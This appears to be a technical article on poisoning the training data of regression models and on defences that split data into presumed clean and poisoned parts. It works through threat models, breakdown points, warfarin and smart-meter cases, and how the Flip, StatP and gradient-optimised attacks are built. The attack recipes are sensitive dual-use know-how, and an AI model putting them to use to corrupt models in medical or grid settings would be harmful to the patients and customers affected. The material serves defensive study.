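# Data poisoning of regression models, and defences that divide the training data to find the poison

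## How poisoned training data changes a regression model

Regression predicts a number, such as the dose of a drug a patient needs or the hourly output of a power plant. An analyst fits a model to past cases in which the number is known, then applies it to new cases. Data poisoning is an attack on those past cases, which are called the training data. Someone who can add or alter training records can make the fitted model predict wrongly without tampering with the model directly.

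Research on poisoning began with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, and Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger could find no other when they wrote *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020). Regression gives an attacker more options because a numerical label can be wrong by any amount, whereas a category is either right or wrong. It also lets the defender measure how large an error is. One family of defences uses the size of these errors to divide the training set into a part presumed clean and a part presumed poisoned, by fitting a model to one part and measuring how badly it predicts the other.

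### Least squares, ridge and kernel ridge

Each training sample consists of features and a label. The features are what the analyst will know about a new case before making a prediction, such as a patient's age and weight. The label, or target, is the number to predict. The simplest model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant.

The residual of a sample is its label minus the model's prediction. A least-squares fit uses the weights and constant that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. Dividing that sum by the number of samples gives the mean squared error, or MSE. Because the residuals are squared, one that is three times as large adds nine times as much to the sum, so a few samples far from the rest can dominate the fit.

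With many features and few samples, a least-squares model also fits chance patterns in its training data. Ridge regression reduces this by adding a penalty to the quantity being minimised. The penalty is a measure of the size of the weights multiplied by λ, the regularisation strength. A larger λ gives a smoother, flatter function. Values of λ can't be compared directly between papers, because the penalty is not always added to the same quantity. Jagielski and colleagues add it to the mean of the squared residuals, while Lin, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Model Residuals as Shields*, a study of poisoned data in electricity grids, add it to the sum. With 10,000 samples, the same λ is 10,000 times weaker when the penalty is added to the sum.

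Kernel ridge regression does the same job for curved relations. It starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two samples are. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training samples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

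Here y is the list of labels, K the table of similarities between every pair of training samples, and I the identity matrix. Each sample, poisoned or not, changes the curve mostly near itself. If λ is close to zero and no two samples share the same features, the curve passes through practically every label, including the poisoned ones, and the residuals are almost zero. To learn anything from residuals, a defender therefore needs a model that is too rigid to fit every label.

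Researchers judge the finished model by its test MSE, the mean squared error on clean samples kept out of training. They usually compare it with the test MSE of an oracle, a model trained on all the clean training samples and none of the poisoned ones.

### Two bad labels among eight

Take eight training samples without any features, so that the model is a single constant c. Six labels equal 0. The other two equal 2, and an attacker put them there. Least squares minimises

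6c² + 2(2 − c)²

and the minimum lies at c = 0.5, the average of the eight labels. The oracle, fitted to the six clean labels, is 0. On new clean samples, whose labels are also 0, the poisoned model has a test MSE of 0.25 and the oracle has none.

The poisoned fit misses each clean sample by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, and each of the two poisoned samples by 1.5, for a squared error of 2.25, nine times as much. The poisoned samples are a quarter of the data but account for three quarters of the total squared error. A defender who knew nothing about the attack could discard the two worst-fitting samples, fit again and get 0. The poisoned samples stand out because the attacker had to place their labels away from the clean data to shift the fit.

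This signal is distorted, though, because the defender measures residuals from a fit that the poison has pulled partway towards itself. Measured from the oracle, the squared residuals would be 0 for the clean samples and 4 for the poisoned ones. The poisoned fit makes the clean samples look worse and the poisoned ones look better. Real clean labels also vary. If the six zeros had been spread between −1 and 1, some of them would have had residuals close to those of the poison.

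### What a threat statement has to fix

A defence that works against one attacker may do nothing against another, so a claim to have cleaned a training set means little without a description of the attacker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, maintains a vocabulary for such descriptions. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026. It sorts attacks by learning method, by stage of the system's life cycle, and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which act through software tools, and is open for comment until 18 December. The bulletin also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the series previously used "AI". The finished edition, NIST (2025), provides the working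 definitions for the poisoning of ordinary predictive models.

That edition calls the ability to insert or modify training samples "training data control". An attacker can inject poisoned samples into a clean set, which stays intact, or tamper with samples already in the set. Lin and colleagues point out that injection requires access to the database and is impossible where the number of entries is fixed in advance, while tampering can happen as the sensors take their readings. The eight labels look the same either way. If the attacker injected the two 2s, a perfect defence recovers all the original data. But if the attacker overwrote two genuine readings, those readings are lost, and the defender can at best train a model on six samples instead of eight.

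An attacker may also control only part of a sample. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, distinguish between attackers who can change only labels, only features, or both. NIST calls the restriction to features "label limit" and attacks under it "clean-label poisoning". The term "clean-label" is unfortunate because the sample is still poisoned, with its features altered to do harm.

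The size of the permitted change matters as much. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who may shift features and labels by a bounded amount from one who may replace samples. Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker set any value within the range of the training data. In the running example, a defender who rejects labels above 2 limits the shift that two bad samples can cause to 0.5. Without that check, one label of 800 among seven zeros moves the constant to 100, although such a label would be easy to notice.

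Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system: the training data, the model architecture, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as λ that the analyst chooses before training. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Jagielski and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who lacks the training set but has a similar dataset and knows both the features and the learning algorithm. Under NIST's definitions, this attacker is gray-box. The black-box attacker of Müller and colleagues also has a similar but smaller dataset, and does not know what kind of regression the victim uses. Readers comparing "black-box" results should check which definition each paper uses.

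An attacker may also know the model without knowing the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, but not the defence. NIST calls an attack adaptive if it takes the defence into account. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks therefore doesn't show how well it works against an attacker who knows how it operates.

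Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim. NIST separates availability breakdown, where poisoning degrades predictions across the board, from integrity violation, where the attacker wants particular predictions to go wrong and leaves the others alone. These are also called indiscriminate and targeted attacks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues further distinguish attackers who want errors of any kind from those who want a specific error, which in regression could mean predictions that are always too high. Research on regression has concentrated on general damage, which test MSE measures. An attack on a handful of chosen cases could leave test MSE almost unchanged.

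### How many samples an attacker can reach

Papers compute the remaining quantity, the poison ratio, in two ways. Lin and colleagues and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of all training samples. Jagielski and colleagues mostly use α = p/n, the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share of all samples is then α/(1 + α), which they misprint as "n/N" instead of p/N. For example, an attack at α = 0.20 poisons 0.20/1.20 = 16.7% of the training set. The two measures are nearly equal at low ratios, but α reaches 1 when half of the training set is poisoned.

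The plausible poisoning ratio depends on what the attacker has to break into. If many people contribute records independently, one malicious contributor controls only their own records. The warfarin-dosing data that Müller and colleagues attacked came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. Jagielski and colleagues make the same argument for crowdsourcing and network traffic, where an attacker can reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants or packets, and they note that earlier work rarely went above 20%. Their second reason for considering only low ratios is that learning an accurate function from more heavily poisoned data may not be feasible.

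The first of these arguments fails for sensors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that industrial and internet-connected equipment tends to come from a few suppliers, so many devices have the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who can compromise one device can compromise the others with little extra effort. Such an attacker may prefer to poison many samples slightly rather than a few samples badly, since small changes are harder to notice. Lin and colleagues make a similar case for electricity grids and point to an earlier evaluation of sensor tampering at ratios up to 0.7. These arguments rest on how little effort an attack would take, not on counts of real incidents, but they do mean that a defender should count groups of devices that share a vulnerability rather than individual devices. If one manufacturer made 600 of a utility's 1,000 meters, for example, a flaw in its firmware could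 expose 60% of the data to tampering.

The ratio also governs how clearly the residuals separate the two kinds of sample. Keep eight samples in all, clean labels at 0 and poisoned ones at 2, and vary how many are poisoned:

| Poisoned samples out of eight | Share of all samples | Poisoned divided by clean (α) | Fitted constant | Squared residual, clean | Squared residual, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
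| 1 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.56 |

With one poisoned sample, the squared residual of the poison is about fifty times that of a clean sample. With three, it is less than three times as large. With four, the difference disappears, and with more than four, the poisoned samples are the majority and the clean samples have the larger residuals.

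### The breakdown point, and why it stops at one half

Statisticians had a measure of this kind of fragility, the breakdown point, long before anyone spoke of poisoning. It is the smallest proportion of a dataset that someone has to replace to push an estimate beyond any bound. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace it to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in 1983. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives the two standard cases. The average of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one extreme enough value can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of about one half. If eight labels all equal 0, replacing three of them with enormous values leaves the median at 0, but replacing a fourth makes the median enormous too.

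No reasonable estimator does better, where "reasonable" means that adding c to every label adds c to the estimate. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, a published reply to that paper, proves this using two corrupted copies of a dataset with an even number of samples. One copy adds c to the first half of the labels, and the other subtracts c from the second half, so each alters half the samples. The first copy equals the second with c added to every label, so the two estimates must differ by exactly c. As c grows, at least one of them must move arbitrarily far from the original estimate. The same argument applies to regression, where adding c to every label should raise every prediction by c.

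For example, if four labels are 0 and four are 100, nothing in the data shows which four are genuine. The limit applies only if the estimate must follow the data. An estimator that always returns 7, an example from the reply, has a breakdown point of one but is useless. The limit also doesn't apply to a defender with outside information, such as a few samples known to be clean.

One half is the highest possible breakdown point, and a robust method does not automatically reach it. An M-estimator replaces the square in least squares with another function of the residual, usually one that grows more slowly. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) cites a 1984 finding by Huber that, for M-estimators of a centre that use a bounded function, the breakdown point can lie anywhere between 0 and one half, depending on how the sample is arranged. The breakdown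 point also concerns only unlimited damage. In the running example, the least-squares constant of 0.5 has not broken down in this sense, but it is still wrong. When every label must lie between 0 and 1, as in many poisoning experiments, a prediction made by averaging labels cannot grow without limit, but it can still be bad enough to harm a patient.

Two robust methods are standard baselines. Huber regression, the best-known M-estimator, squares small residuals but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits how much a distant sample can shift the fit. If the penalty switches from squared to linear at a residual of 0.3, the fitted constant for the eight labels is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and it stays at 0.1 even if the attacker raises the two bad labels from 2 to 2,000.

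RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random subset of the samples, counts how many of all the samples lie within a chosen error of that model, and repeats this many times. It keeps the model with the highest count. In the example, that model is the value 0, which fits six samples, while the value 2 fits two.

Studies disagree on how well such methods withstand a deliberate attacker. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, Müller and colleagues found that the mean absolute error of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99, while that of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Jagielski and colleagues argue that both Huber regression and RANSAC fail when the attacker makes the poisoned samples resemble the training data and picks the ones that mislead the fit most. Both findings can be true because the attacks differ. Huber regression limits the effect of a sample's residual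 but not of its features, so a poisoned sample with extreme features can still tilt the whole line.

### Dividing the data as a defence

Huber regression keeps every sample in the training set and reduces the influence of some. A defence by division instead splits the samples into those presumed clean and those presumed poisoned, and the analyst then trains on the first group. For the eight labels, the right division separates the six zeros from the other two labels. A constant fitted to the zeros is 0, which fits them perfectly and misses each of the other two labels by 2, a squared error of 4. Lin and colleagues describe the general procedure as training a model on one tentative group, measuring its error on the other, and using that error to revise the division.

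Separating poisoned samples from clean ones is difficult because there are so many possible divisions. Eight samples allow 256, or 28 if the defender knows that exactly two are poisoned. Ten thousand samples allow more than any computer could try. Every practical method therefore searches among the divisions using some rule to compare them, and the methods differ mainly in that rule.

NIST uses "data sanitisation" for removing suspect samples before training, and "robust training" for changing the training procedure so that bad samples affect the model less. Dividing the data to find poisoned samples can be either, depending on whether the analyst keeps the cleaned data or only the model. NIST also describes defences that split the training data into separate groups, train a model on each and combine the predictions, without identifying which samples are poisoned.

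Two figures measure how good a division is. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the defender flagged:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP counts poisoned samples flagged, FP clean samples flagged by mistake, and FN poisoned samples missed. If a defender flags both poisoned 2s and one of the clean zeros, recall is 1, precision is 2/3, and the constant fitted to the remaining five samples is still 0. If the defender instead flags only one of the 2s, precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 1/2, but the constant fitted to the remaining seven samples is 2/7, or about 0.29. Missing a poisoned sample does more harm here than discarding a clean one because the zeros are interchangeable. In real data, a discarded clean sample may be one of the few from an unusual patient or an unusually hot day, and losing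 it leaves the model with little data for predicting similar cases.

Someone cleaning a real dataset cannot compute either figure, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers can compute them because they make the poisoned samples themselves.

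## Building test attacks by simple rules: additive, noise, flip and statistical

To measure a defence's precision and recall, a researcher takes a dataset presumed clean, poisons part of it and records which samples were poisoned. The researcher must set the test samples aside before poisoning, because otherwise the test MSE would partly measure agreement with the poison. Studies usually rescale every feature and label to run from 0 to 1, so that one attack setting works on many datasets. The original data are rarely entirely clean. If a sensor failed years ago and left a wrong reading in the data, flagging that reading counts as a false alarm.

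The number of poisoned samples needed for a given poison ratio depends on whether the attacker injects new samples or alters existing ones. Starting from 8,000 clean samples, a ratio of 0.2 requires injecting 2,000 samples or altering 1,600. Lin and colleagues note that injection at a ratio of 0.9 makes the dataset ten times as large, which caused one of the defences they tested to run out of memory.

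The cheapest test attacks follow a fixed rule and need no optimisation. Four of them are common in work on regression:

| Attack | Poisoned label | Features | Route | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | y + δ, with the same δ every time | Unchanged | Tampering | Control of some labels |
| Noise corruption | y + δ, with a new random δ each time | Unchanged | Tampering | Control of some labels |
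| Flip | The end of the permitted range farther from y | Copied from a real sample | Injection | A similar dataset and the permitted range |
| StatP | The end of the range farther from the model's prediction | Random, then rounded to 0 or 1 | Injection | The mean and covariance of the training data, and answers from the trained model |

### Adding a constant

Lin and colleagues set δ = 2 in their additive attack, after scaling the labels to run from 0 to 1. The running example is a small version of this attack, in which raising two of the eight labels from 0 to 2 moved the fitted constant from 0 to 0.5. More generally, if an attacker adds δ to a randomly chosen share ε of the labels, a least-squares fit rises by about ε × δ everywhere. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 2, predictions rise by 0.4, or 40% of the range of clean labels, and the test MSE rises by about 0.16.

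The attack comes from research on electricity meters. Lin and colleagues credit it to Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, who falsified the records of 200 household meters in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2022). Their attacker controls between 20% and 70% of the meters for three months and raises or lowers each reading by a random amount, averaging 50 to 300 watts. The attacker needs access to the meters but no knowledge of the model. Injecting extra records would not work, because a utility registers every physical meter.

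The attacker in that study wanted to get later false readings past the utility's alarm, not to spoil predictions. The utility tracks a ratio computed from all its meters and raises an alarm when deviations in this ratio add up to more than a threshold learned from past data. Poisoning the past data widens the thresholds, so the false readings pass unnoticed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues were surprised that subtraction alone widened both the upper and the lower threshold. Three months of lowered readings in one year pulled down the level that the system treated as normal for the season, and the untouched readings from the other year then looked too high. The clean zeros in the running example acquired residuals in the same way.

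Meter readings can be falsified in either direction in practice. Bhattacharjee and Das (2018), in *Detection and Forensics against Stealthy Data Falsification in Smart Metering Infrastructure*, write the false readings as P + δ and P − δ, where P is the true consumption. Subtraction is electricity theft, while addition could be the work of a rival utility trying to inflate the bills of its competitor's customers. In their "camouflage" attack, half of the compromised meters read high and the other half read low, so one group of customers pays for the other while the total hardly changes. They cite a 2012 case in Puerto Rico, where people physically tampered with meters, as evidence that someone can compromise a large fraction of a network. Bhattacharjee, Madhavarapu and colleagues, in *Attack Context Embedded Data Driven Trust Diagnostics in Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2020), add a Dutch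 case in which a manufacturer installed many meters that read six times too high. Nobody proved whether this was deliberate or an error. To imitate those meters, a tester would have to multiply the labels rather than add to them.

The size of δ matters more than where it came from. Household consumption in the data that Bhattacharjee and Das used has a standard deviation of at least 400 watts, so their falsified readings mostly stay within the normal spread. They calculate that an attacker who adds or subtracts an average of 325 watts on 80 of 200 meters shifts the overall mean by 130 watts, which is within its ordinary fluctuation, and still misreports about $75 worth of electricity a day. With δ = 2 on labels between 0 and 1, by contrast, every poisoned label lies between 2 and 3, so anyone who knows the permitted range can find them all without a model by checking which labels exceed 1.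 Perfect detection at δ = 2 is therefore weak evidence for a defence. A more informative test would lower δ step by step until it is no larger than the typical residual of a clean sample.

Which samples the attacker poisons also affects how hard the test is. Random selection spreads the poison evenly. If the attacker instead compromises every meter in one town, and the features reveal the town, a flexible model can learn the inflated readings as a local pattern, so the poisoned samples have almost no residual.

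### Adding noise

Noise corruption imitates a fault in data collection, such as a worn sensor. Lin and colleagues add a fresh draw from N(0, 0.2), a normal distribution centred on zero, to each label they corrupt. The size of the noise is unclear because 0.2 could be the variance or the standard deviation. In statistics, the second number is normally the variance, which would make the standard deviation √0.2, or about 0.45. But many authors write the standard deviation there, and Lin and colleagues wrote their method in Python, where the normal-distribution functions in NumPy, the standard numerical library, also take the standard deviation.

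The two readings give quite different tests. If 0.2 is the variance, about 18% of the corrupted labels move by less than 0.1. If it is the standard deviation, about 38% do. These samples are labelled as poisoned although they are nearly as good as clean ones, and no method that looks at residuals could be expected to find them. Lin and colleagues also attribute the lower precision and recall they measured under noise to small draws, which hardly affect the model.

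Noise with a mean of zero also does little damage, because upward and downward errors largely cancel. If the noise corrupts 1,600 of 8,000 labels, a fitted constant typically moves by about 0.002, even on the larger reading of 0.2, compared with 0.4 under the additive attack. The damage would be greater for a model with many parameters and few samples. For most purposes, though, low recall matters less on this attack than on others. A tester could make the recall easier to interpret by reporting it separately for labels that moved a long way.

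### Flipping labels to the far end of the range

Additive poison at δ = 2 falls outside the permitted range of labels. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger designed Flip to stay inside it, because a label such as a room temperature of −400 degrees would raise suspicion. The attacker needs some samples from the same domain as the training set, called the substitute data, and the lowest and highest labels that would pass as genuine. The algorithm copies real samples and gives each copy the allowed label farthest from its true one.

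Suppose the substitute data has five samples with one feature each, labels can range from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants two poisoned samples.

| Sample | Feature | Label | Distance to the farther end | Injected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Feature 0, label 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 | None |
| C | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| E | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Feature 1, label 0 |

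For each sample, the algorithm calculates the furthest its label could move, which is the larger of the label's distances to 0 and to 1. It then selects every sample whose distance is at least the second-highest, here 0.90. These are A and E, whose labels are closest to an end of the range. The algorithm copies each selected sample, keeping its features but changing its label to the opposite end of the range.

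Suppose the training set contains the same five samples. Adding the two copies barely changes the average label, from 0.53 to 0.52, so a check on the average would not detect them. But the slope of the least-squares line falls from 0.84 to 0.02, which almost erases the fitted relation between feature and label. At a feature value of 0, the prediction rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

Flip, as printed in the paper, contains an error that anyone implementing it would need to correct. To decide which way to move a label, Müller and colleagues compare it with half the difference between the maximum and minimum, ½(γmax − γmin), instead of the midpoint, ½(γmax + γmin). The two are equal only when the minimum is 0. For room temperatures between 15 and 30 degrees, the printed threshold is 7.5, while the midpoint is 22.5. Every label exceeds 7.5, so the algorithm would move them all to 15, and a label of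 15.5 would hardly change. The error did not affect their experiments, where labels ran from 0 to 1.

Tied labels can push the poison ratio above what the attacker asked for, because the algorithm selects every sample that reaches the cut-off. The ratio is also limited because each substitute sample yields at most one poisoned sample. Lin and colleagues let the attacker use the full training set as substitute data, so Flip's ratio cannot exceed 0.5 in their tests.

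Flip resembles two rules that Jagielski and colleagues used to create starting points for an optimised attack. Inverse flipping replaces a label y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. Both apply to randomly chosen training samples, whereas Flip selects the samples whose labels it can change the most. Flip imitates a contributor who submits realistic cases with badly wrong answers, such as a record that gives the maximum dose of a drug for a patient who needs a very low one.

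### StatP and the corners of the data

Jagielski and colleagues designed the statistical attack, StatP, after studying how optimised poison behaves against linear regression. The most effective poisoned samples ended up near the corners of the feature space, where every feature is at its minimum or maximum. StatP goes there directly:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data.
2. Draw random samples from a multivariate Gaussian, the many-variable form of the normal distribution, with that mean and covariance.
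3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the trained model for its prediction at that corner, and choose the label, 0 or 1, that is farther from it.

If a draw has the features (0.7, 0.2), StatP rounds them to (1, 0). If the model predicts 0.3 there, the poisoned label is 1. The attacker doesn't need the training set, the learning algorithm or its settings, but does need a trained model that answers queries. This is realistic when a model is already in use and its owner regularly retrains it on new data, such as data from medical devices, and the attacker controls a few of those devices. Müller and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many other settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues class both StatP and Flip as limited-knowledge attacks, which is a more accurate term than "black-box".

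StatP is effective against linear models given how little time it takes. On three datasets, it generally did somewhat less damage than the best optimised attack, though it equalled that attack in two cases and beat it by 11% in one. It generated its poison in a tenth of a second or less, while the optimised attack took more than five minutes on the house-price data. It also worked nearly as well when Jagielski and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from a different sample of the same data.

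StatP poison did less harm to nonlinear models. When Müller and colleagues added 10% poison to the training data of a neural network, its MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The network is not the best evidence, because it seems to have fitted poorly even on clean data, where most models in the study had an MSE of around 0.003. But the errors of kernel ridge and support vector regression, which are also nonlinear, rose only slightly too.

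The reason is that few genuine samples lie in the corners. A linear model has one weight per feature for the whole space, so a wrong label in a corner tilts its predictions everywhere. A kernel model can bend towards the corner without changing much elsewhere. With the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) and γ = 1, the similarity between a corner and a clean sample in the middle of the feature space is 0.08 for 10 features and 0.00005 for 40, so poison in the corner has practically no influence on the prediction in the middle.

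Jagielski and colleagues describe StatP samples as similar to the training data because they come from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. This is true before rounding, but afterwards it holds mainly for features that were already 0 or 1, such as yes-or-no answers, and much less for measurements such as age or weight.

Flip succeeds where StatP fails because Flip's poison contradicts clean samples with nearly the same features. If a clean sample has the label 0.10 and an injected copy has the label 1, no function can match both, and the least-squares prediction is 0.55. With 20 similar clean samples, the prediction would be about 0.14, so Flip does the most harm where data are sparse.

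This difference also affects detection. A kernel model that fits StatP poison leaves small residuals in the corners, so a defence based on residuals will probably miss the poison. The missed poison does little harm until a new case falls near one of these corners. Flip poison can't leave such small residuals unless the model is flexible enough to pass through nearly every label.

### Flip on 26 datasets

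Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 public datasets, using 1,000 to 10,000 samples from each. They gave the attacker a quarter of each dataset as substitute data, trained on 60% and tested on the remaining 15%. They attacked seven kinds of regression model. Four were linear: ridge, Huber, lasso and elastic net. Lasso and elastic net are similar to ridge but use different penalties. Three were nonlinear: a neural network, kernel ridge and support vector regression. They chose each model's settings by cross-validation on the poisoned data, as an analyst unaware of the poisoning would.

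With 4% poison, the MSE of most models was about twice as high as without it, and it kept rising roughly in a straight line up to 10%, the highest level they tried. Averaged over all seven models, Flip did more damage than StatP. (They probably calculate these percentages relative to the clean samples, as the formula in their defence implies. In that case, 4% is a poison ratio of 3.8%.)

Huber regression and support vector regression were largely unaffected. Support vector regression ignores errors below a set size and penalises larger ones only in proportion to their size. As with Huber regression, this prevents a label at the wrong end of the range from dominating the fit. These results date from 2020 and show what a simple attack did to undefended models. Newer attacks place their poison more carefully, so the results are best read as a historical baseline.

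### The warfarin case

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow margin of safety: too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium pooled patient records to train models that predict the right dose. Müller and colleagues used this dataset to test what one malicious contributor among the 59 could do. Such a contributor might be a malicious doctor, a company trying to damage a competitor's reputation, or someone betting on a fall in its share price. They added 2% Flip poison, slightly more than the average contributor's share of the data. With the split they used for the 26 datasets, that is fewer than 70 false records.

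They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the prediction errors, ignoring their direction. They counted a predicted dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the patient's true therapeutic dose. They then cleaned the poisoned data with iTRIM, a defence that keeps the samples with the smallest errors, and retrained the models.

| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poison | Error after cleaning | Fall in acceptable doses, poisoned | Fall in acceptable doses, cleaned |
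|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | 22.3% | 1.1% |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21.3% | −0.8% |
| Huber | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | −1.1% | −0.8% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | 21.1% | 0.5% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | 11.4% | −2.8% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | 14.1% | 2.9% |
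| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21.1% | 0.0% |

A negative fall is an increase. The median error rose by about 30%, from 8.49 to 11.07, and about 21% fewer patients would have received an acceptable dose. Even on clean data, the average error was more than 6 milligrams a week, the largest acceptable error for the median dose of 30 that Jagielski and colleagues give.

Cleaning brought the median error back to 8.51. Any remaining difference from the clean result is too small for this experiment to resolve, since the neural network did slightly better on the cleaned data than on the original, probably by chance. Support vector regression recovered least, and its error after cleaning was still 0.34 above the clean figure. The poison had also raised its error more here than its results across the 26 datasets would suggest.

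The recovery shows that iTRIM removed the harmful part of this poison. The study reports the retrained models' errors but not precision or recall, so it's unclear how many clean patient records iTRIM also removed. The attacker didn't adapt to the defence either. In the table, Huber regression trained on the poisoned records without cleaning had an error of 8.46, slightly lower than ridge regression's error after iTRIM had cleaned the data. An analyst facing only this attack could therefore have changed the loss function instead of cleaning the data.

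## Building test attacks by optimisation

Flip and StatP place poison by a fixed rule, without checking how much damage each sample does. In an optimised attack, the attacker adjusts the poisoned samples step by step, calculating how each change would alter the trained model and keeping the changes that raise the error. This takes longer and requires the attacker to know more, but it usually does more damage.

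### A training problem inside the attacker's problem

Jagielski and colleagues write the attack as a bilevel optimisation problem, which is one whose objective depends on the solution of a second problem. The attacker chooses the poisoned samples Dₚ that make the trained model's error W on clean validation data as large as possible:

maximise W(D_val, θ\*) over Dₚ, where θ\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ Dₚ, θ)

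Here θ stands for the model's weights and constant, D_tr for the clean training samples, and L for the quantity the defender minimises in training, such as the mean squared error plus a ridge penalty. The attacker poisons the dataset, and the defender then trains on it.

To improve a poisoned sample, the attacker needs to know how W changes when the sample moves. W is measured only on clean validation data, so the sample affects it only by changing the trained parameters θ\*. The attacker therefore needs two derivatives, one for how W changes with the parameters and one for how the parameters change with the sample. The first is easy to calculate, but the second must account for the training step. Estimating it by trial and error would mean retraining the model for every small change to every feature.

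Ridge regression offers a shortcut. Training stops where the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero, which is the optimality condition. If the attacker moves a poisoned sample x_c slightly and the defender retrains, the gradient must be zero again, so the direct effect of the move and the effect of the new parameters must cancel:

∂(∇L)/∂x_c + ∇²L · ∂θ/∂x_c = 0, and so ∂θ/∂x_c = −(∇²L)⁻¹ · ∂(∇L)/∂x_c

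In ridge regression, the matrix of second derivatives, ∇²L, depends only on the features and λ, so solving one set of linear equations gives the exact derivative. Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers have to approximate the derivative numerically.

The full attack starts from a set of poisoned samples. It moves one sample at a time along the gradient, keeps it within the permitted range, and then retrains the model. It goes through the whole set repeatedly until the error stops rising.

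### Leverage

The model y = wx, a line through the origin, has only one parameter. Take ten clean samples, all at (0.5, 0.5). Least squares gives

w = Σxy / Σx² = 2.5 / 2.5 = 1

One poisoned sample at (1, 0) adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so w falls to 2.5/3.5 = 0.714. A poisoned sample at (0.2, 0) adds only 0.04 to the denominator, so w falls only to 0.984. On new clean samples at (0.5, 0.5), the first poisoned sample gives a test MSE of 0.0204, more than 300 times the 0.00006 from the second.

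The optimality condition explains the gap. With a ridge penalty λw² added to the sum of squared residuals, the condition is

Σ xᵢ(wxᵢ − yᵢ) + λw = 0

Differentiating it with respect to the poisoned label y_c gives

(Σxᵢ² + λ) · dw/dy_c − x_c = 0, and so dw/dy_c = x_c / (Σxᵢ² + λ)

Without a penalty, the sensitivity is 0.286 for the sample at x = 1 and 0.079 for the one at x = 0.2. A larger λ reduces the sensitivity, but it also lowers the slope fitted to the clean data alone. With λ = 1, the sensitivity at x = 1 drops to 0.222 and the clean-data slope drops to 0.714, as low as the poisoned sample pushed it before.

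The sensitivity multiplied by x_c is the sample's leverage, the fraction of any change in its label that carries over to the model's prediction for that sample. The leverage is 0.286 at x = 1 and 0.016 at x = 0.2. Without a penalty, it depends only on the features.

High leverage also helps to hide the poison. The sample at (1, 0) lies 1 below the clean line but only 0.714 below the fitted one, because it has pulled the line towards itself. Five such samples, making up a third of the data, would lower w to 1/3 and leave every sample, clean or poisoned, with a residual of size 1/3. In the example of eight labels without features, the residuals became equal only when half of the labels were poisoned.

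### The starting point

The same method gives the effect of moving the poisoned feature:

dw/dx_c = (y_c − 2wx_c) / (Σxᵢ² + λ)

At (0.2, 0), this is −0.155 without a penalty, so moving the sample to the right lowers the slope further. Gradient ascent moves it to (1, 0), the edge of the permitted range.

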